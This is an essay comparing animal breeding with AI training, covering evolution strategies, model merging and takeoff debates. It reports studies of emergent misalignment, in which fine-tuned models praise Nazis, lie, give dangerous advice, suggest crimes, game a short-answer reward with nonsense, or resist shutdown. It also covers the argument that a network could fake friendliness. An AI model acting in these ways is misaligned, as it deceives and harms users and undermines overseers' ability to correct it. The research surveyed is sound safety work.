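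Frank also describes how strong selection in one direction uses up the variation in that direction, which mutation may take a long time to restore. Gradient descent doesn't depend on a stock of variation, so if the slope is just as steep after one step, the next step can be just as long.

Training does produce correlated responses, because different behaviours depend on the same weights. When a small step reduces one loss, A, another loss, B, changes by roughly:

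ΔB = −η × (∇A · ∇B)

The dot product multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. Suppose a network has only two weights, with slopes of 3 and 1 for its coding loss and −2 and 1 for its politeness loss. The dot product is −5. With η at 0.001, a step on coding lowers the coding loss by 0.010 but raises the politeness loss by 0.005. The dot product is analogous to a genetic covariance. Developers can calculate it before the step, but only for behaviour they have thought to score.

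The shared form of the equations is weak evidence that breeding and training lead to similar results. Frank presents his formula as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and it covers most learning algorithms. Some writers on AI go further and claim that mutation and selection are equivalent to gradient descent when the steps are small. Critics object that the random noise in the two processes follows different patterns. They also expect a population on a complicated fitness landscape to split into separate lineages, whereas gradient descent moves a single network.

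### The cost of blind variation

Two methods can follow the same gradient but need very different amounts of computation. A breeder of networks could start with a network that has a billion weights, make 10,000 copies, and add a small random change to every weight in each copy. The breeder would then score all the copies and average the best 1,000 to make the next network.

The following calculation illustrates where that step leads and is not a published result. It assumes that the random changes are independent and have the same standard deviation, which is the unit of distance. It also assumes that the score is not affected by chance and changes linearly over such short distances.

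1. Each mutant moves some distance along the gradient, and this part of its movement alone affects its score. Across the mutants, the distance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The best tenth therefore average 1.755 units uphill, which is the selection intensity for keeping a tenth of a flock.
2. Each mutant also moves in nearly a billion other directions. Together these add up to √1,000,000,000, or about 31,600 units sideways. Averaging 1,000 independent mutants divides this by √1,000, which leaves 1,000 units.
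3. The cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient is 1.755 / 1,000, or about 0.002. A step straight uphill would have a cosine of 1, and a step at right angles to the slope would have a cosine of 0.

The new network is better than the old one, but almost all of the change is sideways. A gradient step of the same length would improve the score about 570 times as much. The breeder would need more than three billion mutants to move as far uphill as sideways. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a gradient, finds the exact uphill direction for a batch of examples with a few times the computation needed to run the network on them once.

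The sideways movement is a form of drift. It is so large here because a billion weights vary at once. With 1,000 weights, the same selection would give a cosine of 0.87.

### Networks trained by mutation

These methods are called evolution strategies. The earliest, from the 1960s, compared one parent with one mutated offspring and kept the better one. Later versions moved the parent towards a weighted average of many mutants. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues applied evolution strategies to deep networks and roughly matched reinforcement learning on games and control tasks. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2017 work and its early successors used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights.

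Many researchers assumed that the method would be hopeless for language models, which have billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues tried it on models with 0.5 to 8 billion, using only 30 mutants per step:

1. The program makes 30 mutants by adding random noise to every weight of the parent model.
2. Each mutant answers the training questions. It always chooses the most probable next word, so luck in choosing words does not affect its score.
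3. The program converts each score to a z-score, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations.
4. It multiplies each mutant's random changes by that mutant's z-score, averages the results and moves the parent a small way in that direction.

A mutant with a below-average score has a negative z-score, so the update moves the parent in the opposite direction from that mutant's changes. A breeder cannot do this with a poor sheep and can only keep it from having lambs.

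The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950, it can answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives results for five of the seven models.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
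| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 to 21.4 for versions of reinforcement learning. They usually matched reinforcement learning's accuracy with less than a fifth as many evaluations. The researchers also tuned the settings separately for each model in the reinforcement learning runs, but used the same settings for all the evolution runs. However, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) points out that most of this evidence comes from a single puzzle.

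In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for giving short answers. When trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. A small penalty for straying too far from the original model did not stop this, but larger penalties did. When trained with evolution strategies, the model did not produce nonsense, even without a penalty. The researchers suggest that a network that has found a way to cheat is usually surrounded by mutants that score badly, so a method that averages over mutants tends to avoid it. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

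### Why thirty mutants can be enough

By the earlier calculation, a population of 30 should be far too small. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for a model with seven billion weights, each step goes about 15,000 units sideways for every unit uphill. That is much worse than the 570 to 1 in the example, yet the models improved.

Sideways movement matters less than the cosine suggests. On a perfectly straight slope it costs nothing, and it does harm only where the landscape curves downwards. In a simplified form of Dailey and colleagues' model, the average gain from a step is:

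gain = α × ρ × g − α² × C / (2N)

Here α is the step size, g is the steepness of the slope, C is the total downward curvature over all directions and N is the number of mutants. ρ is the correlation between the mutants' scores and how far uphill they lie, and it corresponds to accuracy in the formula for a breeder's yearly gain.

The number of mutants appears only in the second term. Adding mutants therefore reduces the harm from sideways movement but does not make the network climb faster, so there is little left to gain once that harm is small. When Dailey and colleagues trained a model on small Sudoku puzzles, the improvement per step levelled off at about 30 mutants.

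They also found that every mutant could be worse than its parent while the parent kept improving. In two 500-step runs, a fair share of the mutants beat the parent at first, but later almost none did. A breeder who bred from the best of 30 inferior lambs would get a worse flock. The network avoids getting worse because its step is much smaller than the mutations. With the researchers' settings, a mutation typically changes each weight by 0.001, but the combined step changes it by only about 0.00009. If harm grows with the square of the distance, the step does about 1/120 as much harm as an average mutation.

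The mutants' scores are still informative because all the mutants are almost exactly the same distance from the parent. Moving that far lowers their scores by about the same amount, so the remaining differences partly reflect which mutants moved in a direction that improves the score. Smaller mutations sometimes produced a mutant better than the parent, but training was slower because fine unevenness in the scores obscured the useful differences. Taking only the best mutant and shrinking its changes also worked less well than combining all 30.

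Repeated steps also reduce the ratio of sideways to uphill movement, because uphill movements add up while sideways movements go in different directions and partly cancel. If the uphill direction stayed the same for 500 steps, the ratio would fall from about 15,000 to about 700.

Dailey and colleagues describe this as a new kind of optimisation, different from gradient descent, but in their own model the average step still points along the gradient. The main difference is the huge amount of noise that the network tolerates.

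That tolerance probably depends on pretraining. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that adjusting a small number of quantities, each of which shifts many weights together, was enough to fine-tune common pretrained models well. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this is why they could use small populations. If only a few directions matter for a task, most of the sideways movement has little effect on the score.

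Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested the starting point more directly by adding random changes to pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the more often a random change improved its score on a task. They then made up to 5,000 mutants of a model, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. With the same amount of training computation, this roughly matched standard methods, although it needed 50 models to answer each question. The same procedure achieved almost nothing with untrained networks of any size.

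Some of these improvements came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. On a set of mathematics questions, a model with three billion weights gained 19.0 percentage points from correct answers that it had previously put in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had previously got wrong. A large part of GRPO's gains also came from formatting. A small random change can be enough to fix a model's formatting, so such gains make blind search look more powerful than it is.

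The scoring system also affects how many mutants are needed. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that a finely graded score has worked with a single mutant, while right-or-wrong scoring has often needed about 30. If two mutants get the same number of questions right, right-or-wrong scoring gives no basis for choosing between them. A breeder would have the same trouble with scales that weighed sheep only to the nearest ten kilograms.

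Population size therefore need not grow with the network. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the number of mutants needed for stable training even appeared to fall as models got larger. But most of these results are for fine-tuning. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes pretraining a language model without gradients and attributes the success to very large populations. Dailey and colleagues did train a network from random weights with only 16 mutants, but it had just 60,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits.

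### Side effects of sideways movement

Changes to the weights that don't affect the score could still damage an ability that the score doesn't measure. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that models trained with evolution strategies end up much further from their starting weights than models trained with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* argues that they can lose abilities they learned earlier.

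Qiu and colleagues' results on short answers suggest the opposite. At about the same reward, the model trained by mutation had changed its answers only half as much as the one trained with GRPO, on a standard measure of the difference between two models' outputs. These findings need not conflict, because a model's weights can change a lot without changing its answers much. Whether a model forgets something probably depends on the task and the length of training.

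Gan and Isola found that the random mutations that most improved one task tended to make others worse. A mutant might be better at mathematics and worse at chemistry, much as the heaviest sheep might be less fertile. Averaging many mutants should cancel some of these losses, but not those that regularly come with the higher score.

### Crossing two networks

Developers can also combine networks that have learned different things, which is the nearest equivalent to crossing two breeds. In the simplest kind of model merging, each weight of the new network is a weighted average:

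merged weight = p × weight in model A + (1 − p) × weight in model B

Takuya Akiba and colleagues used evolution to search for good merging recipes. In such a search, the program tries different values of p for different parts of the network, scores the merged models and makes new recipes from the best ones.

Blind variation takes much less computation here because there are far fewer numbers to choose. For a recipe with 100 proportions, the same calculation as before shows that averaging the best 10 of 100 random variants gives a step with a cosine of about 0.5. The cosine was 0.002 for a billion weights, even with a hundred times as many variants. Most of the computation has already gone into training the parent models, usually with gradient descent.

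Like breeding, merging models by simple averaging usually works only when the parents are related. The models usually have to be fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, because otherwise their corresponding weights may have unrelated functions. Unlike a lamb, which inherits whole copies of its parents' genes, a merged network gets a blend of its parents' weights. Developers can also keep both parents unchanged and try another proportion if the first result is poor.

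### A small genome and a large network

Yudkowsky and Soares describe another difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection changes a genome, which then has to build a brain, while gradient descent changes every weight in the network directly. They accept that both processes blindly adjust inner parts to produce a required outward behaviour.

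The human genome has about three billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes of information, much of it repetitive. The 405 billion weights of the language model Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that natural selection added only a few bits to the human genome per generation. Gradient descent calculates a correction for every weight on every batch of text, so they think it can learn more from a thousand batches than natural selection does in a thousand generations.

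Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI training might not produce real friendliness because a large network has much more room than a genome. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but a small genome couldn't hold complete instructions for faking it. Genes that made people care about their friends were a simpler solution. A large network can hold a huge number of conversational patterns, so it could learn what a friend would say without acquiring a friend's motives. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent also favours simple solutions, but think it does so far less strongly than natural selection.

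If this is right, the tame foxes are less reassuring about AI than they seem. Belyaev's group could also change behaviour only through the genome, and one of the changes that made the foxes friendly was that fear set in at a later age. A pup had no large store of memorised responses that would let it imitate a fox that liked people. The success of the fox experiment may therefore depend partly on a limit that AI training does not have.

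Others, such as MacAskill, see the same precision as an advantage for developers. But precise corrections help only if the score distinguishes the motive developers want from an imitation of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think natural selection is better than gradient descent in at least one respect. Genetic changes can produce whole new ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts the numbers in a fixed design. They guessed that the language models of 2024 relied on a vast collection of fairly shallow patterns, but by August 2025 they thought newer models were less shallow.

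### Nearer to breeding or to engineering

Pretraining is the stage least like breeding because it starts from random weights that can do nothing useful, whereas every breeder starts with a working animal. Fine-tuning is closer to breeding because it starts from a model with many abilities, and the result depends heavily on that model. Gan and Isola demonstrated this with small networks that continued curves on a graph. Small random changes to an untrained network had almost no useful effect. When a network had been trained on several kinds of curve, randomly changed copies of it continued the same line in many different ways. A network trained only on straight lines drew them almost perfectly, but its changed copies varied little.

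Copying a network is much more like engineering than breeding. Lambs inherit only part of their chosen parents' advantage, whereas an exact copy of a network has all the abilities of the original. Developers can test copies in thousands of situations at once, or go back to an earlier version if a change turns out badly. But luck can still mislead them. If they try many versions on a short test and keep the highest scorer, it will probably do worse on new questions, for much the same reason that lambs fall short of their chosen parents.

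Developers also choose the examples and rewards, which gives them more control over a model's experience than a breeder has over an animal's. A sheep reacts to its feed and housing with drives inherited from wild ancestors, while a network starts with no drives. A pretrained model, however, already has habits learned from more text than anyone could read.

The calculation of each step is also closer to engineering than to breeding. But an engineer who thickens a bridge's beam can usually explain why the bridge will be stronger, whereas AI developers mostly cannot explain a change in the weights this way. Like breeders, they find out what they have made by testing it, and can miss a change in behaviour that they did not test for.

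## A language model fine-tuned to write insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write computer code with security flaws. The model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its training examples contained only code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions or interests of the people it should serve, and here the misalignment spread from one narrow habit to many other situations. The effect resembles a correlated response in breeding, such as the leg trouble that came with fast growth in chickens, so it gives some evidence on whether developers can forecast side effects as breeders can.

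### The training set and its controls

Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each followed by an answer with a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning. The group then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Nature Asia, summarising the version that appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model.

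The 20 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that Betley's group picked the eight questions afterwards because they had produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe two control sets from the original experiment:

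| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a program | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | Help with a program | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The educational set is the more informative control, because its answers are identical to those in the insecure set. Learning to write insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the effect. Betley's group suggested that the effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. An assistant seems malicious if it slips a security hole into a stranger's program, but not if it gives a teacher a flawed example.

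### A persona as the shared cause

Two traits of an animal often change together because some genes affect both. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues proposed a similar shared cause for language models (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model may learn to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character, or persona, makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the loss on the training set. It also makes the persona's other behaviour more likely.

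Wang's group at OpenAI showed that training on subjects other than code could also produce the effect. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and each set produced broad misalignment. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect. A reward is a single number, like a breeder's score for an animal, and contains far less information than a written answer. The researchers took the effect's appearance even with so little information as a sign that the model might already have a representation of general misbehaviour that training could easily strengthen.

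They then looked for that representation inside GPT-4o:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into distinct features, to identify 2.1 million features.
2. They measured each feature's activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
3. They artificially raised or lowered these features while the model was answering, and found the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour.
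4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten features to work out what it represented.

The strongest feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising its activation made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others were linked to sarcasm.

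Being able to raise and lower misalignment by adjusting a feature is better evidence that the feature causes it than finding that the two increase together. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four other models, where raising a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the internal directions for such traits form early in pretraining and still work after post-training. This supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already present, much as Belyaev's selection worked on friendliness that some foxes already had.

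However, a single evil persona is probably too simple an explanation. Different training sets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of those mixtures. For example, the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested and reports that measured misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

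### Inoculation prompting

Developers can greatly reduce the effect by changing the training prompt without changing the answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for testing. The models still learned to write insecure code but seldom misbehaved elsewhere. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the method cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 to about 3 per cent.

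Tan's group also tried the method on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the training examples, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest this happens because training changes a model less when the instruction already makes the answer likely. In a standard language model, the loss pushes up the internal score of the correct next word with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. If an instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the strength drops from 0.9 to 0.1, so there is less pressure to change how the model behaves without the instruction. The wording matters, since an instruction that described the model as a writer of code, without mentioning flaws,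 did not prevent misalignment. They think the educational requests in Betley's control set worked in much the same way.

However, the misbehaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues tested several remedies with the standard questions and then with added cues. For the first two remedies, the cue was a request to format the answer as code, and for the third it was a mention of preparing class materials.

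| Training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chat examples (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code with educational requests (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1% |

Models trained with inoculation prompts had the same weakness. Even a harmless instruction such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back some misalignment, though it had no such effect on the original model. As with the commercial hens that laid well in single cages but killed one another in shared ones, the standard test did not include the conditions that caused trouble.

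The second row of the table is more encouraging, since later training on ordinary examples left little misalignment even with the cue. Wang and colleagues had found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent on the standard prompts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly quick recoveries, but traced them largely to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned. It is therefore unclear how long a quick repair would last.

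### How often misalignment follows

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Larger models were more susceptible, but the effect did not appear consistently across models.

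The misalignment also appeared late in training. On average, an affected model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before its misalignment became statistically significant. In five of the seven affected runs, developers could have avoided significant misalignment by stopping training early, when the model had already learned at least 90 per cent of the task.

In breeding, a correlated response usually keeps pace with the main response instead of lagging like this. The ratio between the two stays fixed as long as the genetic variances and covariances do not change. Sheep that have made 93 per cent of an expected gain in weight should already show about 93 per cent of the expected loss in fertility.

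A threshold may explain part of the difference. As with the elite foxes, a gradual internal change might not show up in behaviour until it passes some level. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of a training set was bad, though the model still gave no misaligned answers. Those appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. A developer who monitored the feature could have noticed the change before it affected the answers.

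### Forecasting the side effects of a training set

A breeder can estimate a genetic correlation from an unselected flock and use it to forecast a side effect before choosing any parents. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, come close to this with language models. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one subject, then measured how often the same fault appeared in others. The two rates fell near a straight line after a conversion based on the bell curve:

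z(other subject) = α + β × z(trained subject)

Each z is a rate converted to a point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, with that share of the curve below it. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The slope, β, measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If training makes a model give unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time, the forecast rate of unsafe advice on home repairs is 31 per cent. If the medical rate is 84 per cent, the forecast rises to 54 per cent.

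For each of 14 pairs of subjects, a line fitted to all five models had an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. In a harder test, the line was fitted to four models and used to predict the fifth, and the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe answers. In one model, unsafe sports advice spread to medical questions with a slope of only 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the others.

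When changes to the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread, they mostly reduced the trained behaviour too. This doesn't necessarily contradict the benefits of early stopping, because the studies measured different kinds of spread. Bad medical advice is closer to bad home-repair advice than insecure code is to violence. Schreiber and Goldstein also found misalignment harder to separate from the task when they trained models on medical data.

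Mukherjee and colleagues could reduce the slope for unsafe answers by training only the last few layers of a network. A breeder using ordinary selection has no comparable control over which genes contribute to a gain.

The method forecasts how far a known fault will spread, but it requires first training models on the data in question. This is like forecasting a sheep's growth on poor pasture from its growth on good pasture, which would not reveal that selection for growth will also affect fertility.

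Other methods try to give a warning before training. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector for a trait is the difference between a model's average internal activity when it shows the trait and when it does not. The only human input is a written description of the trait. Developers can use these vectors to monitor a model or screen its training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. This is closer to measuring an unselected flock. Both methods still need someone to choose the trait or the questions, so they remain open to Sabien's objection that nobody controls what nobody measures.

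People do poorly at predicting how a model will behave from its training data alone. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 training sets that each raised the rate of one of eight unwanted behaviours. Many of the sets looked like ordinary training data. The group then asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read samples from some of these sets and pick a behaviour that each set would cause.

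| Who predicted | Picked any behaviour the set caused | Picked the behaviour the search had targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The language model's score of 86 per cent somewhat overstates its skill. When it missed the targeted behaviour, it usually answered that the trained model would resist being shut down, which happened to be true of 67 per cent of the sets. But the search selected for sets whose effects were hard to guess, so ordinary training data may be easier to judge. Some sets did not produce their side effect when the researchers trained on them again.

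The same problem has occurred in a commercial model. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, made only after release, that training on a set of business-skills data had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic left out that training for Opus 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, judges the newer model more honest but somewhat worse at resisting malicious instructions, probably because the omitted training had also taught that skill. Poultry breeders face a similar trade-off when breeding for better legs means giving up some growth.

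### Where the comparison with breeding fails

A genetic correlation describes inherited differences among the members of a population. A single model is not a population, so it has no heritable variance to measure. Developers can train many copies with different settings and compare them, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, but the differences between those copies come from training, not inheritance. Developers can also first test a small part of the data on a spare copy, but misalignment appears so late in training that a short trial could miss it.

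Breeding has no counterpart to the apparent purpose of training data. A ram sires the same lambs whether the breeder chose him for his wool or by mistake. In Betley's experiment, the same insecure code had different side effects depending on why the user seemed to want it. This happens because the request is part of what the model learns from, so a developer has to consider what an example implies as well as what it teaches the model to do.

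That implication can be hard to recognise. Tan and colleagues also produced misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on a matching set of popular tastes had no such effect. The researchers suggest the model somehow associated the unpopular tastes with malice, since the instruction about being an evil assistant reduced the misalignment here too.

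## AI progress since 2023 set against the breeding records

Forecasters who expect AI to improve suddenly often cite the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano (2018) replied in *Takeoff speeds* that this jump is weak evidence about AI, because evolution had not been selecting for the abilities that improved. If he is right, breeding is the better precedent, since breeders keep selecting for the traits they want. Epoch AI and METR have now tracked AI ability for long enough to compare it with the breeding records.

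### The argument from selection targets

Natural selection among chimpanzees mostly favored being good at a chimpanzee's life, rather than making tools, doing science or building up culture. Those abilities overlap only a little with what a chimpanzee needs, so simple changes that would have greatly improved them could fail to spread for millions of years. Once our ancestors' circumstances made these abilities useful, selection could spread such changes quickly. Even then, selection was poorly targeted at these abilities, because it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on knowledge that helps the whole group.

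Something similar happened on a smaller scale in chicken breeding. The breast muscle of broilers at first grew only in proportion to the rest of the body, then much faster once customers wanted breast meat. Someone tracking only the relative size of the breast would have seen no change for decades and then a rapid increase, even though breeders had steadily increased body weight throughout.

Christiano argues that AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly even if other properties change abruptly. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, so even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than most economists expect.

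The AI researcher Richard Ngo later named this the changing selection pressures argument, according to *Changing selection pressures argument*, a wiki entry on its history. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), he reduced it to two questions: whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will keep pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. He gave a 50 per cent chance that the answer to the first is yes and a 30 per cent chance for the second, and said that both questions were very hard to pin down.

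### Breeding chimpanzees for culture

Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have nothing like human language and teaching, and gave each a rough probability of being the most important:

- Culture is not very useful to a species until its other mental skills are close to human (40 per cent).
- Culture would be useful, but natural selection does not directly favour it (45 per cent).
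- Culture is too complex for such a species to acquire (15 per cent).

Christiano's argument fits the explanation that selection does not favour culture. Language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners need some reason to trust what they hear. Ngo doubted that these obstacles were decisive, because animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation, probably starting among relatives. He still gave this explanation the highest probability, partly because he found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. Three thousand years is about 120 chimpanzee generations, not many more than the Illinois maize had been through by 2005.

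Some arithmetic supports the idea that culture is useless until other skills are good enough. If each learner in a chain copies a skill correctly with probability p, the first mistake occurs on attempt 1/(1 − p), on average. That is attempt 10 at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. A gradual improvement in memory could therefore make culture valuable quite suddenly, whatever traits selection had favoured. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a species might acquire them one at a time.

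In the discussion under his post, Ngo imagined another breeding programme, in which people bred monkeys by choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. He leaned slightly towards thinking that their progress would be about as sudden as ours. A commenter expected it to be much smoother, provided that the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. That condition matters, because if none of the monkeys showed any sign of culture to begin with, the breeders would be as stuck as the fur farmers who wanted two litters a year from their foxes.

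Another explanation of the human leap makes it less relevant to AI. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that when most animals die, everything they learned is lost, and only a slight change in the species' genes carries over. Humans use culture to pass on part of what they learn. If that accounts for the leap, our ancestors advanced by ending an enormous waste of learning, and AI could repeat the leap only if its training wastes something comparable. Developers can already copy a trained network exactly, so AI training may have less waste to eliminate.

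*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* objects that a trait that sets modern humans apart need not have started the leap. Chihuahuas, unlike wolves, are loyal and harmless, but their ancestors need not have been unusually loyal to begin with, since breeders could have added that trait later. Likewise, children's capacity to absorb knowledge may have grown after culture became important.

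### Whether developers could overlook something

Ngo was more pessimistic about the developers. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*, and other sciences have overlooked ideas of similar importance. Because computers keep improving, a neglected idea may bring a larger gain the later somebody tries it.

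How much a new idea improves a system's performance depends on how ideas and computing power combine. Suppose the idea raises the quality of the system's method from 1 to 2. If performance is quality plus computing power, the gain is 1 whenever the idea arrives. If performance is quality multiplied by computing power, the gain is 10 when computing power is 10, and 100 when it is 100. Ngo guessed that AI had moved from something like addition to something like multiplication, as researchers came to rely less on knowledge of particular subjects. If so, late ideas would make progress more uneven.

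He therefore thought AI should be compared with fields that depend on a resource that is rapidly getting cheaper, such as DNA sequencing. Dairy breeding is close to this, because breeders had to wait years for a cheap DNA chip before they could use genomic selection. Once they had it, the Holsteins' yearly gains became larger, but there was no visible jump in milk. This is only one case, and the time it takes to raise a cow would have smoothed out almost any jump.

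Ngo also doubted that developers can specify what they want to their training algorithms. They might train on whatever is easy to score and hope that broader skill follows. Christiano's premise would then fail, because developers would be training for a score rather than for usefulness. Egg breeders similarly selected hens for their output in single cages, when farmers needed hens that laid well in groups.

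A commenter replied that Ngo was asking the wrong question about developers. Even if developers were no better than evolution at improving AI, the commenter would expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging systems by usefulness. Similarly, a physicist with years of practice in other mathematics might learn abstract algebra very fast when she needs it. Her ability in algebra would jump, but her ability in physics would not, because she had been working on physics all along. The commenter added that deeper understanding can cause jumps, as it did with nuclear weapons.

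The breeding records support this reply more than they support any other part of the debate. The Illinois breeders knew nothing about the genes for oil and used a crude rule for choosing ears, yet oil content rose at a roughly steady rate for a century. But they were also selecting among many variants with small effects. If the useful variants had been few and had large effects, oil content could have jumped even with a consistent target. Darwin thought the short-legged ancon sheep had appeared in a single step of this kind.

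Another reader calculated that Ngo's own probabilities gave Christiano a 15 per cent chance of being right, if Christiano needs a yes to both questions and the answers are independent. But Ngo had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, because he was not confident that he had chosen the right questions. Other readers pointed out that a yes about chimpanzees could even count against Christiano, because if a few simple changes would transform a chimpanzee, the same might be true of a neural network.

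### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line in 2021. He agreed that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, and that general ability should grow somewhat differently when people aim for it. But he thought the leap in human ability was evidence about what kinds of mind are possible, whatever evolution had been selecting for. Our ancestors' brains evolved as they chipped handaxes and outwitted one another, and with few further genetic changes those brains could also design nuclear power stations. Some designs evidently generalise that widely, and AI researchers could come across one.

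Breeding records are not evidence against this. They measure oil, weight, milk, speed and friendliness, none of which produces new abilities as it increases.

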